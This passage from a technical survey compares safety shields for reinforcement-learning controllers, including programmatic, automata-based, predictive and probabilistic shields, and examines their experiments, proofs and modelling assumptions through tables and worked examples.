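Zhu and colleagues tested their method on 15 simulated systems, including a pendulum, a quadcopter, a model of blood sugar in diabetic patients, a cooled data centre and platoons of cars. They trained a network for each system, built a shield for it on a desktop computer, and ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each. Every fallback program consisted of linear pieces, and every certificate had degree 4.

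The method found a shield for all 15 systems, in between 41 and 1,217 seconds. The table gives six of them.

| System | Variables | Pieces in the program | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 seconds |
| Car suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 4 | 998 seconds |
| Platoon of four cars | 8 | 4 | 609 seconds |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 seconds |
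| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 1 | 618 seconds |

The number of variables does not reliably predict how long a shield takes to build. The pendulum has only two variables, but its shield took almost as long as the one for the platoon of eight cars. The pendulum's safety specification is tight, allowing it to lean at most 23 degrees, and no single linear program covered all the initial states. Each additional program requires another round of fitting and proof, often after failed attempts on larger regions.

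The shields prevented every violation in the simulations. They added between 2% and 10% to the running time on 14 of the systems and 21% on the oscillator, where the network repeatedly let the system drift towards the limit. The oscillator's shield intervened in 93,703 of 5 million steps, or about 2%. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe action. They attribute the rest to the large penalty for unsafe states used in fitting the program, which favoured safety over resemblance to the network.

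A shield can also intervene far more often than the unshielded network fails. The network for the eight-car platoon failed in 40 runs without a shield, but its shield intervened 1,080 times. After a correction, the network often output another unsafe action at the next step, so the shield had to correct it several times before the platoon reached a state that the network could handle.

The fallback programs also work as controllers by themselves, but in all 15 systems they took more steps than the shielded network to reach a steady state. The difference was tiny for an electric motor, while for a self-driving car the program took 3.5 times as long.

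The main experiment has only two baselines, the network without a shield and the program without the network. The results therefore show that the shields worked and added little overhead, but not whether another kind of shield would have intervened less.

### Raising the degree

Zhu and colleagues then varied the degree of the certificate on three systems. For the platoon of eight cars, verification took 172.9 seconds at degree 2 and 540.2 seconds at degree 4, and it found no adequate invariant within two hours at degree 8. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 reduced the number of interventions by 14%, from 43,952 to 37,990. (These counts are much higher than the 1,080 in the main experiment, so they are best compared only with each other.)

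For the self-driving car, which has four variables, verification took 25.1 seconds at degree 8, compared with 24 at degree 4. But the shield's runtime overhead rose from 7% to 27%, because it had to evaluate a longer polynomial at every step, and it intervened only 4% less often. A higher degree can make verification impractical on a large system, and even on a small one the added overhead can outweigh the benefit.

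### Is the network needed to find the program?

Zhu and colleagues tried to learn a linear program directly, without a network, for a pendulum whose control action had to stay between $-1$ and $1$. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe program, despite many tuning attempts. Imitating a trained network quickly produced one. This is a single example, but it supports their decision to start from the network.

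After training the networks, they also made the cart's pole 0.15 metres longer, made the pendulum heavier or longer, and put an obstacle in the car's way. The old networks failed in 3 to 203 of 1,000 runs. New shields, computed from models that included the changes, prevented all of these failures. Each shield took 239 to 581 seconds to build, whereas training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds.

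### REVEL: updating the shield during training

Zhu and colleagues build a shield from a trained network, so the shield can't protect the system during training. A designer could write a shield before training, but a program written without knowledge of the policy may have a small invariant and block many of the actions needed for learning. Anderson and colleagues address both problems with REVEL, a training method that starts with a simple hand-written shield and replaces it several times as the network improves.

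REVEL always has a network, a fallback program $P$ and an invariant $\varphi$ that proves $P$ safe. Its shield uses the worst-case test described earlier, so it accepts the network's action only if every possible next state lies in $\varphi$. The network and its shield together form the combined policy $h$. Training repeats a cycle of three operations.

1. **Lift.** A new network learns to imitate the current program $P$. The combined policy $h$ now behaves roughly like $P$, but it has a network that can improve.
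2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network to reduce its cost. The program and the invariant stay fixed, so the proof still applies whatever the network becomes.
3. **Project.** A search looks for a new program that behaves as much like $h$ as possible and is provably safe. This program and its invariant form the next shield.

The projection is the hard part. The programs are piecewise linear, and REVEL refines one by splitting a region in two with a plane and fitting a separate linear program on each side. It keeps the new program if that program resembles $h$ more closely than the old one.

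Each fit must also stay within the set of safe programs, which is too complicated to compute in full. REVEL therefore finds a small box of coefficients around the current program and proves that every program in the box is safe. It adjusts the coefficients to improve the imitation, and if this takes them outside the box, it moves them to the nearest point inside. It then finds a new box around the updated program and proves that box safe. Repeating these steps can move the coefficients far from their starting values, although each proof covers only a small region around the current program.

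The proofs use abstract interpretation, which follows sets of states instead of single ones. The verifier starts with a box that contains all initial states, computes another box that contains every state reachable from it in one step, and repeats this for each later step. If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the program is safe for that many steps. The boxes may include states that the system can't reach, so this method can reject a safe program, much as a coarse grid can.

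### What interventions do to learning

When the shield intervenes, the executed action doesn't depend on the network, so that step gives no direct information about how to improve it. Anderson and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the shield intervenes with probability at most $\zeta$, the estimated direction of improvement is off by at most

$$O(\beta + L\zeta),$$

where $\beta$ is the error from sampling and $L$ limits how quickly the true direction changes from one policy to another. They then show that, over $n$ cycles, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best possible program by at most

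$$O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}+\varepsilon} + \beta + L\zeta\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the estimates and $\varepsilon$ the error of the projection. More cycles shrink only the $1/n$ term, so if a shield keeps intervening, longer training won't close the gap that it leaves. The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong simplification for neural networks, but it still gives a reason to replace a strict shield during training.

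### Ten tasks, and where the time went

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten tasks and computed five new shields at even intervals in each training run. The table gives the total time for shield updates and its share of the training time.

| Task | What the policy must respect | Time on shields | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | Not going over the hill behind it | 1.5 hours | 74% |
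| Road | A speed limit | 2.6 hours | 91% |
| Road in two dimensions | A speed limit | 5.4 hours | 95% |
| Noisy road | A speed limit | 3.6 hours | 93% |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | A speed limit | 7.1 hours | 97% |
| Obstacle beside the route | Not entering the obstacle | 7.7 hours | 87% |
| Obstacle on the route | Not entering the obstacle | 6.0 hours | 83% |
| Racing loop | Not entering the obstacle it circles | 4.4 hours | 79% |
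| Pendulum | A limit on angular velocity | 2 minutes | 8% |
| Cruise control | Not hitting the car ahead | 1 minute | 5% |

Excluding the last two tasks, whose specifications are relatively simple, shields took 87% of the time on average. Going from one dimension to two only doubled the shield time on both roads, but these systems are small.

REVEL also needs a lot of preparation. Anderson and colleagues wrote a worst-case model of each task by hand. Each model had to be piecewise linear for verification to be feasible, so they enclosed curves such as sines between straight upper and lower bounds. The first automata-based shields needed hand-made models too, but REVEL also needs an initial shield that has been proved safe.

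For each task, Anderson and colleagues prove that the shielded policy can't violate the specification within a fixed number of steps from any state in $\varphi$. This guarantee suits training runs that last 100 or 200 steps, but it is weaker than the one an inductive invariant would give, which would hold for any number of steps.

### What REVEL's static shield represents

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two learning methods that lack a worst-case guarantee: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) with a penalty for violations, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep a separate safety cost low. Each violated the specification during training on eight of the ten tasks. On the noisy road, DDPG averaged 1,130 violations per training run and CPO averaged 8,526. REVEL's final policies were about as good as or better than DDPG's on seven tasks. They were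 better than CPO's on four tasks and slightly worse on two.

REVEL did better than the third baseline, a "static shield", on four tasks, and the gap was large on the noisy road and the hill. In the cruise-control task, the policy with the static shield braked earliest, while REVEL's policy came closer to the car ahead before slowing down. DDPG and CPO crashed into the car ahead.

The baseline in this comparison is REVEL's own hand-written shield, left unchanged during training. It contains no automaton or winning region, although Anderson and colleagues present the comparison as a test against earlier work with static shields, citing Alshiekh and colleagues as an example.

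The two kinds of static shield are strict for different reasons. A hand-written program may have an invariant that covers only a small part of the safe states, and a better program can cover more. A shield computed from a safety game already allows every action that is safe in its model, so learning more about the policy would not let it allow others, although a finer grid might. The experiment therefore supports updating a programmatic shield, but provides little evidence about whether a fixed automata-based shield would have hindered the policy.

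### Aegis: a linear program and a threshold

Shi and colleagues set out to make programmatic shields cheaper to run. Their method, Aegis, replaces the polynomial check with a comparison between two actions. The shield computes the action $P(s)$ of a linear fallback program and outputs

$$
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } |a - P(s)| \le \lambda,\\
P(s) & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $a$ is the network's action and $\lambda$ is a fixed threshold. For a quadcopter with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, Aegis produced the program $-0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$ and the threshold 0.59. At $\eta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0$, the program's action is $-0.24$, so the shield accepts anything from $-0.83$ to $0.35$. It doesn't predict the next state.

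Aegis first estimates a linear model of the system by making small changes to the state and action and measuring the effects. It then computes a linear program using the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory that balances deviations from the target state against the effort of correcting them. To verify the program, Aegis computes the largest set of states from which the program always keeps the linear model in the safe region. If some initial states lie outside this set, Aegis uses them as counterexamples, adjusts the program and tries again.

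Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the method of Zhu and colleagues on eight control systems, some of which were variants of the same task. The table gives averages over the eight.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Aegis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 2.2 |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB | 3.9 |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 | 1.5 |
| Time to build the shield | 337 seconds | 112 seconds | 3.0 |

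Aegis did better on all four measures in every system, but the reduction in interventions was uneven. Almost two thirds of the total reduction came from one version of the cart and pole, where the count fell from 1,941 to 1,133. In four of the eight systems, interventions fell by less than 17%.

The older method also took longer to build shields for larger networks, while Aegis took hardly any longer. Shi and colleagues suggest that constraint solving causes this increase. Imitating the network seems a likelier cause, because the older method has to query the network repeatedly to fit each program, while the solver never processes it.

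Shielding with Aegis made the networks slower to reach a steady state. The unshielded networks took 13.3 steps on average and the shielded ones took 23.6, which is close to the 25.1 steps that Aegis's shields took when they controlled the systems without a network.

### Does a proof cover the threshold?

No proof covers it. Aegis verifies the fallback program on the assumption that the program is always in control. It then chooses $\lambda$ by Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning a setting when each trial is expensive. Each trial runs the network and the fallback program together in simulation, and the optimizer looks for the threshold that minimizes

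$$\log(V+1) - \frac{V^*}{I+1}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of violations, $I$ the number of interventions, and $V^*$ the number of interventions needed to prevent a violation. A threshold with no violations in these runs may still allow one in a run that the simulator didn't produce.

The one-variable system from the section on abstraction illustrates the gap. Its next state is $1.2x + u + d$ with $|d| \le 0.1$, and the program $-0.5x$ keeps the state between $-2$ and $2$. Suppose an Aegis-style shield uses this program with $\lambda = 1.5$, and the policy's action is always 1.5 further outward than the program's. With the worst disturbance, the state goes from 2 to 3.0, 3.7, 4.19 and 4.53 without the shield ever intervening. No controller can guarantee safety once the state is past 4.5.

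A smaller threshold can be proved safe by treating the permitted difference as an extra disturbance. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $|x| \le 2$,

$$|x'| \le 0.7 \times 2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2,$$

so the system stays within the invariant. But this shield is stricter than one that checks the invariant directly. At $x = 0$ every command from $-1$ to $1$ is safe, and the threshold rejects half of them. The same holds in general. If an invariant proves a threshold safe, every action within the threshold keeps the system in that invariant, so the direct check would accept it too. Aegis can therefore intervene less than a direct check of a given invariant only by accepting some actions that this invariant does not justify.

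Shi and colleagues also provide direct evidence that the verified program isn't enough. When they replaced the tuned threshold with random ones, the shielded systems violated their specifications in an average of 117 of 1,000 runs, compared with 79 without any shield. They note that an intervention can create new dangers by changing the system's path, but a sound shield rules this out.

With tuned thresholds, neither Aegis nor the older shields of Zhu and colleagues had a violation in 1,000 runs on any of the eight systems. This is good evidence that Aegis rarely fails in runs like these, with a failure rate roughly below 0.3% on each system. The runs also provide a check on the older shields, whose safety has been proved.

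Aegis also handles only convex safe regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. A room with a pillar in the middle is not convex. The older method does not seem to have this limit, although Shi and colleagues write that it does. It requires the set of valid certificates to be convex, not the safe region. For example, the disc-shaped obstacle discussed earlier has a quadratic certificate even though the safe region surrounds it and so is not convex.

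### Shields that simulate their fallback controller

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest test of REVEL against other shields. The paper is about model predictive shielding, which needs no invariant computed in advance. Before accepting an action, the shield predicts the next state and simulates a backup controller from there for a fixed number of steps. The shield accepts the action if the backup controller can bring the system to a safe standstill. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

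The states that pass this test form an invariant under the backup controller, so the usual induction applies. The shield checks whether a state belongs to the invariant only when needed, so it requires neither a grid nor a polynomial. But it has to run a simulation at every step, and Banerjee and colleagues' version assumes an exact model with no disturbance.

A backup controller that only brakes can stop a robot from ever reaching its goal. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a planner that looks five steps ahead for a recovery that is safe and earns reward. It uses the network's own estimates for rewards beyond the fifth step. They prove that if the planner looks $n$ steps ahead and can search for long enough, the reward lost compared with the best possible action shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$. The value of a reward is multiplied by $\gamma$, a number below 1, for each step it is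 delayed.

They compared both versions with REVEL on five tasks from earlier work. The table gives the average reward at the end of training and the number of times REVEL's shield intervened per run. Neither predictive shield intervened on these tasks.

| Task | REVEL | Simple backup | Backup with planner | REVEL's interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | $-41.6$ | 8.6 | 32.7 | 4.0 |
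| Obstacle on the route | 9.3 | $-1.8$ | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Car climbing a hill | 11.4 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 4.0 |
| Road | 9.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0.8 |
| Road in two dimensions | 11.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |

The shield with a planner beat REVEL on all five tasks and the simple one on four. REVEL's results varied widely over the five training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The last row suggests that blocked actions don't fully explain REVEL's lower reward. REVEL's shield almost never intervened there, but its policy earned less than half the reward of the others, so the shortfall probably comes from the way REVEL trains its network.

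Banerjee and colleagues did not test REVEL on eight harder tasks with moving obstacles, because REVEL needs an explicit worst-case model, which is difficult to write for such tasks. On these tasks, the shield with a planner intervened 24.7 times per run on average, compared with 124.1 times for the simple shield. In the hardest tasks, the goal lay behind two rotating walls with small gaps, and the simple shield kept pushing the robot back from the first gap. The planner took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code, which would be far too slow for a controller that acts every 0.01 seconds.

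*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares its own shield with both predictive shields and with two learning methods that have no shield. All three shields rely on a backup controller.

### Why nobody has settled the comparison

None of these experiments includes an automata-based shield. Zhu et al. base their criticism of finite abstraction on other people's results, and the tool they cite as slow is TuLiP, a toolbox for designing controllers from temporal logic. Shi et al. and Banerjee et al. exclude automata-based shields because the method of Alshiekh et al. works only with finite sets of states and actions.

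That is true of the original method but not of Uppaal Coshy, which Brorholt and colleagues ran on a grid of 1.43 million cells. This weakens the objection only partly for systems with two or three variables, because Coshy's shields come without a proof, and not at all for a platoon with 16 variables.

Research on automata-based shields also lacks tests against programmatic ones. Brorholt and colleagues compare their shields with unshielded policies and other grids, not with programs and invariants. The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues tests different ways of intervening, such as replacing an action or masking it, so its results can't show how the two constructions compare either.

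Two pairs of experiments use similar tasks, but neither pair shows which construction is faster. For a pole on a cart, Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield in at most half a second, whereas Zhu and colleagues needed 998 seconds. However, Brorholt's grid covered only the pole's angle and angular velocity, while Zhu's program also had to keep the cart within 0.3 metres of its starting point. For a car following another car, an earlier grid by Brorholt and colleagues took 36 minutes, while REVEL computed five shields in about one minute. The grid's game had no time limit and used simulated transitions, whereas REVEL's proof covered a fixed number of steps in a hand-made model.

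A direct test on the full cart and pole looks feasible. The original grid had 900 cells for two variables, so the same resolution in four would take about 810,000, fewer than Coshy has already handled. Each cell would need more simulations, because the number of sample points also multiplies with each added variable. Both shields could protect the same network under the same limits, and counting the interventions would show which one restricts it less. A full grid is impossible at 16 variables, so a direct comparison would have to use small systems, where the programmatic construction offers the least advantage.

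## What the guarantees assume and what happens when the model is wrong

A direct test on the cart and pole could show which kind of shield restricts a policy less, but both proofs would still depend on a model of the cart. Each proof covers all behavior its model allows, but doesn't apply to behavior the model leaves out.

### The two theorems side by side

| | Automata-based shield of Alshiekh and colleagues | Programmatic shield of Zhu and colleagues |
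|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | All | All |
| Starting states | The winning region | The invariant |
| Environments covered | Every sequence of events that the abstraction allows | The equations of motion in fixed time steps, with disturbances only if the certificate and the runtime check both allow for them |
| Duration | For ever | For ever |
| Conclusion | No run breaks the specification | No run reaches an unsafe state |
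| Assumed without proof | The abstraction covers the real environment | The equations, time step and disturbance bounds fit the real system |

Strictly speaking, Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers only the fallback program, and the runtime check extends the guarantee to the network.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer use an approximate abstraction of the environment, as long as it permits everything the environment can do. An equation of motion has to be more accurate because it predicts a single next state, and the true next state must fall within the assumed disturbance of that prediction. A designer who doubts the model can add transitions to the game or widen the disturbance bound, either of which usually makes the shield stricter.

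### Outside the abstraction, the controller has already won

Suppose someone empties a bucket into the hot-water tank, and the level jumps from 40 to 50 litres in one second. The abstraction rules this out, so the game moves to the paradise state, where the controller has won. Every action in that state leads back to it. A shield built literally from this game therefore allows every action from then on, including opening the valve at 98 litres.

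The designer can avoid this by restarting the shield from the game state that matches the current level and valve history. If that state is in the winning region, the proof applies from then on, provided the environment behaves as modelled again.

Restarting doesn't help if the warning comes too late. Suppose higher water pressure makes an open valve let in 2.5 litres per second instead of at most 2. The tank holds exactly 93 litres, nobody is drawing water, and the shield allows the policy to open the valve. One second later the tank holds 95.5 litres, which the shield reads as level 95, a normal rise of two. After another second it holds 98 litres, and the rise from 95 to 98 is the first event that the abstraction rules out. The valve must stay open for one more second, which takes the tank to 100.5 litres. Closing it early would avoid this but break the three-second rule.

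*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes this problem for shields in a driving simulator. When the simulator behaves differently from the game, the shield has to react to situations that are unreachable in the game. The experiments used a cautious model that matched the simulator most of the time. This was enough to enforce the specification, but such a model needs tuning for each new application. The repair method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* changes the abstraction and produces a readable account of which assumptions it weakened and why.

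### What an Euler step leaves out

The fixed time steps in the proofs of Zhu and colleagues come from Euler's method, which treats the rate of change at the start of a step as constant until the end:

$$s' = s + t\,f(s,a),$$

where $t$ is the length of the step. They note that this can be a poor approximation when the equations are highly nonlinear, and that more accurate methods exist.

The one-variable system shows how the error can undermine a proof. Suppose its rule $x' = 1.2x + u + d$ came from an Euler step of 0.1 seconds for the equation

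$$\dot x = 2x + 10(u + d).$$

If $u$ and $d$ stay constant during the step, the exact next state is about

$$x' = 1.221x + 1.107(u + d).$$

At $x = 3$, the shield with gain $2/9$ accepts the command 0.8 because the Euler step reaches at most 4.5, but the real system can reach 4.66. From there, no controller can guarantee safety, and the worst disturbance pushes the system past 6 within 12 more steps.

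Shorter steps reduce the error. Zhu and colleagues use steps of 0.01 seconds, which would make the error per step about a hundred times smaller in this example. The proof covers the remaining error only if the designer adds it to the disturbance bound. Euler's method can also make a system look less safe than it is. For a frictionless spring, it predicts swings that grow slightly with each step, while the real swings stay the same size.

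The pendulum's equation contains a sine, which is not a polynomial, so Zhu and colleagues replace it with a Taylor expansion. A cubic expansion, for example, makes the pull of gravity about 0.02% too weak at 23 degrees and 7.5% too weak at 90 degrees. Underestimating gravity is more dangerous than overestimating it when the pendulum has to stay upright. The larger error matters only if the invariant extends to 90 degrees, and the invariant they found for a 90-degree limit covers a much smaller region.

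### A disturbance bound that is slightly too small

Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to data while the system runs can give tight bounds on the disturbance. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so the disturbance will sometimes exceed any bound taken from it. It would exceed a bound of three standard deviations in 0.27% of steps, or about 13 times in one of their 5,000-step simulations. Even a bound of six standard deviations would fail about six times a year in a controller that acts every 0.01 seconds.

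A small underestimate can be enough to lose control. In the one-variable system, the program with gain $2/9$ keeps the state within $|x| \le 4.5$ if $|d| \le 0.1$. Suppose the real disturbance can reach 0.15. At $x = 4.5$ the program already applies the strongest correction, $u = -1$, and the next state can be

$$1.2 \times 4.5 - 1 + 0.15 = 4.55,$$

which is outside the certified set. If the disturbance stays at 0.15, the following states are 4.61, 4.68 and 4.77, and the system passes 6 on the eleventh step. The correction is at full strength throughout.

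The stricter shield with gain 0.5 handles the same mistake better. It accepts an action only if the predicted states stay within $|x| \le 2$, so the real state can reach 2.05. The proof fails there too, but the strongest correction brings the state back to 1.61 or less in one step. A maximally permissive shield lets the policy use the model's whole safety margin, so a slight underestimate of the disturbance can put the system in a state it cannot recover from. If the designer had assumed 0.15, the largest controlled invariant set would have shrunk only from 4.5 to 4.25.

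In the earlier tests with a longer pole and a heavier pendulum, Zhu and colleagues' new shields prevented every failure because their models included the changes. Building a new shield works only after someone has noticed a change and added it to the model.

### Accepting a limited risk

Heck and colleagues study shields that keep the total probability of a violation below a limit, to avoid the strictness of worst-case shields. No such shield can both be safe and allow every safe policy, so they propose several compromises.

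The optimistic shield adds up the risk the policy has taken beyond the safest choices, and restricts the policy only when this sum exceeds the limit. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through, because it assumes the policy would have acted safely in all the situations that did not arise. The pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have acted unsafely in those situations. It is always safe, but in the experiments it was about as strict as a shield that forbids all risk.

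Saturated shields fall between these two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. In the earlier counterexample with two equally likely states and a limit of 50%, a saturated shield could allow the fatal action in one state and block it in the other. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist and give a method that approaches one by adding permitted choices from a log of past behaviour, checking before each addition that the shield would stay safe.

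The table shows results for a policy that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%.

| Task | States | Actions allowed with no risk permitted | Actions allowed by the shield built from a log | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 15 | 2% | 97% | 12.5% |
| Power management | 797 | 77% | 91% | 9.7% |
| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 21% | 66% | 20% |
| Larger drone delivery | 87,000 | 16% | 74% | 20% |

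A simpler kind of shield, which limits only the extra risk of each action, has no such guarantee. In the power-management task, with a limit of 1%, it blocked nothing and the risk stayed at 48%.

The shield can also learn while it is in use, but only between runs. If it were updated after every step, then in a run that reached one of the two states in the example, an update that assumes the other state stays protected could allow the fatal action. In a run that reached the other state, an update could allow the fatal action there in the same way. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but a policy that takes both fatal actions would always cause a violation.

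All these results assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with intervals estimated from data. For each state and action, the method samples many next states and computes an interval for the probability of each outcome. It then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals.

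The shield gives the policy a budget, which is the probability of a violation that it may still spend. With each action, the policy must also declare how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield allows the choice only if

$$\text{worst-case average of the next budgets} \le \text{current budget}.$$

The budget starts at the limit $p$ and cannot grow on average, so the total probability of a violation stays at or below $p$. Every state must receive at least the budget the policy needs to continue safely, so some choice is always available.

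By the theorem, if every interval contains the true probability, any policy that obeys the shield breaks the specification on the real system with probability at most $p$. With $\psi$ possible transitions and an error rate of $\tau$ for each interval, this condition holds with confidence of at least $1 - \psi\tau$. The confidence refers to the sampling, so at 95% confidence, one data set in twenty may produce a faulty shield, and that shield could then be faulty in every run.

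Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a shielded policy can achieve almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the policy has to specify its budgets. In the example with two fatal actions, a policy can assign a budget of 100% to one state and 0% to the other, so in each state the shield has information about the other that it would otherwise lack.

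Worst-case shields are affected by the limits of sampling too, because data alone cannot justify deleting a transition from a safety game. Suppose 100 samples of an action contain no slip. At an error rate of 5%, the confidence interval for the probability of a slip still extends to 3.6%. If that 5% has to cover 1,000 transitions together, the interval extends to about 10%. More samples lower this upper bound but never bring it to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, 459 samples reduce the chance of missing a particular transition to below 1%.

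The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever there was enough data to build one. With few samples, the intervals around the estimated probabilities were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist, or the shield was strict and the policy earned less reward. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

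### Estimating an invariant set from data

The robust shield needs a finite model of everything relevant to safety. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) work with continuous states and a finite list of actions. They look for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$.

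Their main assumption concerns the form of the unknown dynamics. For any region $A$, the probability of landing in it must be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action:

$$P(A \mid x,u) = \sum_{i} \phi_i(x,u)\,\nu_i(A).$$

The designer supplies the features $\phi_i$, but the weights $\nu_i$ are unknown. The method estimates the probabilities it needs by regression and subtracts a margin for error. For a candidate set fixed in advance, the theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that every state that passes the test is safe in this sense.

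The set must be chosen in advance because a search that tries many sets and keeps one that passes tends to favour sets that benefit from errors in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one data set to find a candidate and a second, independent one to certify it. If the search has influenced how the second data set is collected, the confidence no longer holds.

The guarantee also weakens over time. With $N = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 5,000 steps is $0.999^{5000}$, which is less than 1%. The real probability may be far higher, but the theorem does not prove it.

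In a simulated task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, two learning algorithms were trained 30 times each. For each algorithm, the shield raised the number of runs without violations from 9 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with deep Q-learning but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA, a simpler algorithm. Thirty safe runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The theorem's confidence does not apply to these runs, because a separate tuning parameter set the margin for error.

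### Recovery policies that need no model

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy alongside the ordinary one to make violations as unlikely as possible. At step $t$, the shield allows the proposed action if the risk of taking it once and then following the backup policy is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

Their safety theorem limits the total risk to $\epsilon$ under two conditions. The backup policy's own risk from the start must be below $\epsilon$, and the thresholds must add up to at most $\epsilon$. These conditions don't seem to be quite enough, because the two risks can accumulate. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 10%, and the first step carries a 9% risk even under the backup policy. If the run survives, the ordinary policy proposes an action with a 4% risk, and the shield allows it because the threshold for that step is 5%. The total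 risk is

$$0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.04 \approx 12.6\%,$$

although the thresholds can still add up to less than 10%. Requiring the backup policy's initial risk plus all the thresholds to stay within $\epsilon$ would close this gap.

The framework has three modes, which differ in how they obtain the risk:

- With a known model, the program computes the risk exactly, and the limit applies from the first training step.
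- With an estimated model, the program counts observed transitions. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence after enough visits to every state and action.
- Without a model, the program learns the risk directly from experience. The guarantee applies to the policy that training converges to, not to the early stages of training.

In the last two modes, Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that looking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough to detect any action that is too risky.

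"Enough visits" can be a very large number. The theorem requires on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

visits to each pair of a state and an action, where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, $\epsilon'$ the permitted error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $1-\delta$ the confidence. For 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 900 million, apart from a constant factor. The formula is a worst-case bound, and the experiments needed far less. On small tasks such as grid worlds, the method reached the required safety level in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly on the larger ones.

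For tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine the shield with a neural network that learns to predict the environment. On the submarine game *Seaquest*, this version earned more reward than the baselines and rarely broke the specification. Any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions, which nobody has proved.

Waga and colleagues also start without a model, but they learn a finite automaton. Their algorithm merges situations that seem alike, so the shield can block an action because a similar one ended badly. To keep early training possible, the algorithm merges situations only when they share a long stretch of behaviour, and the shield allows actions the policy has never tried, so the first violation of each kind can still happen. Violations during training became significantly rarer, but there is no proof that the shield is safe.

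Most of these methods assume that the shield reads the state correctly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) drops this assumption and learns intervals for the perception system's errors. If those intervals are correct, which holds with a stated confidence, every action the shield allows is safe with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps, and it can weaken quickly as that number grows.

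### The guarantees ranked by strength

| Guarantee | Shields from finite models | Shields over real-valued states |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of permanent safety in a stated model | Alshiekh and colleagues, Corsi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues |
| Proof for a fixed number of steps in a stated model | | REVEL |
| Proof of a limit on risk in a stated model | Heck and colleagues, Goodall and Belardinelli with a known model | |
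| Proof with a stated confidence, based on samples | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, Goodall and Belardinelli with an estimated model | Hashimoto and colleagues, with separate data for certification |
| Evidence from simulation | Uppaal Coshy, Waga and colleagues | Aegis, Goodall and Belardinelli with neural networks |

Both original constructions are in the top row. Uppaal Coshy is in the bottom row because it samples its transitions, and Aegis is there because it tunes its threshold in simulation.

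The ranking compares what each method establishes if its assumptions hold, not how well each shield would protect a real machine. A shield proved safe under too small a disturbance bound can protect the machine less well than a sampled shield with a large margin. The methods in the fourth row have an advantage here because their data can come from the real system, but they also rely on assumptions, such as a known minimum probability or a suitable list of features.

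### What a test on a physical machine could add

Zhu and colleagues, Heck and colleagues, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, Hashimoto and colleagues, and Goodall and Belardinelli all experimented on simulated systems. The driving experiments in *Towards Responsible AI* were also simulated. All these experiments measure how well a shield works when the simulator behaves as expected, or nearly so.

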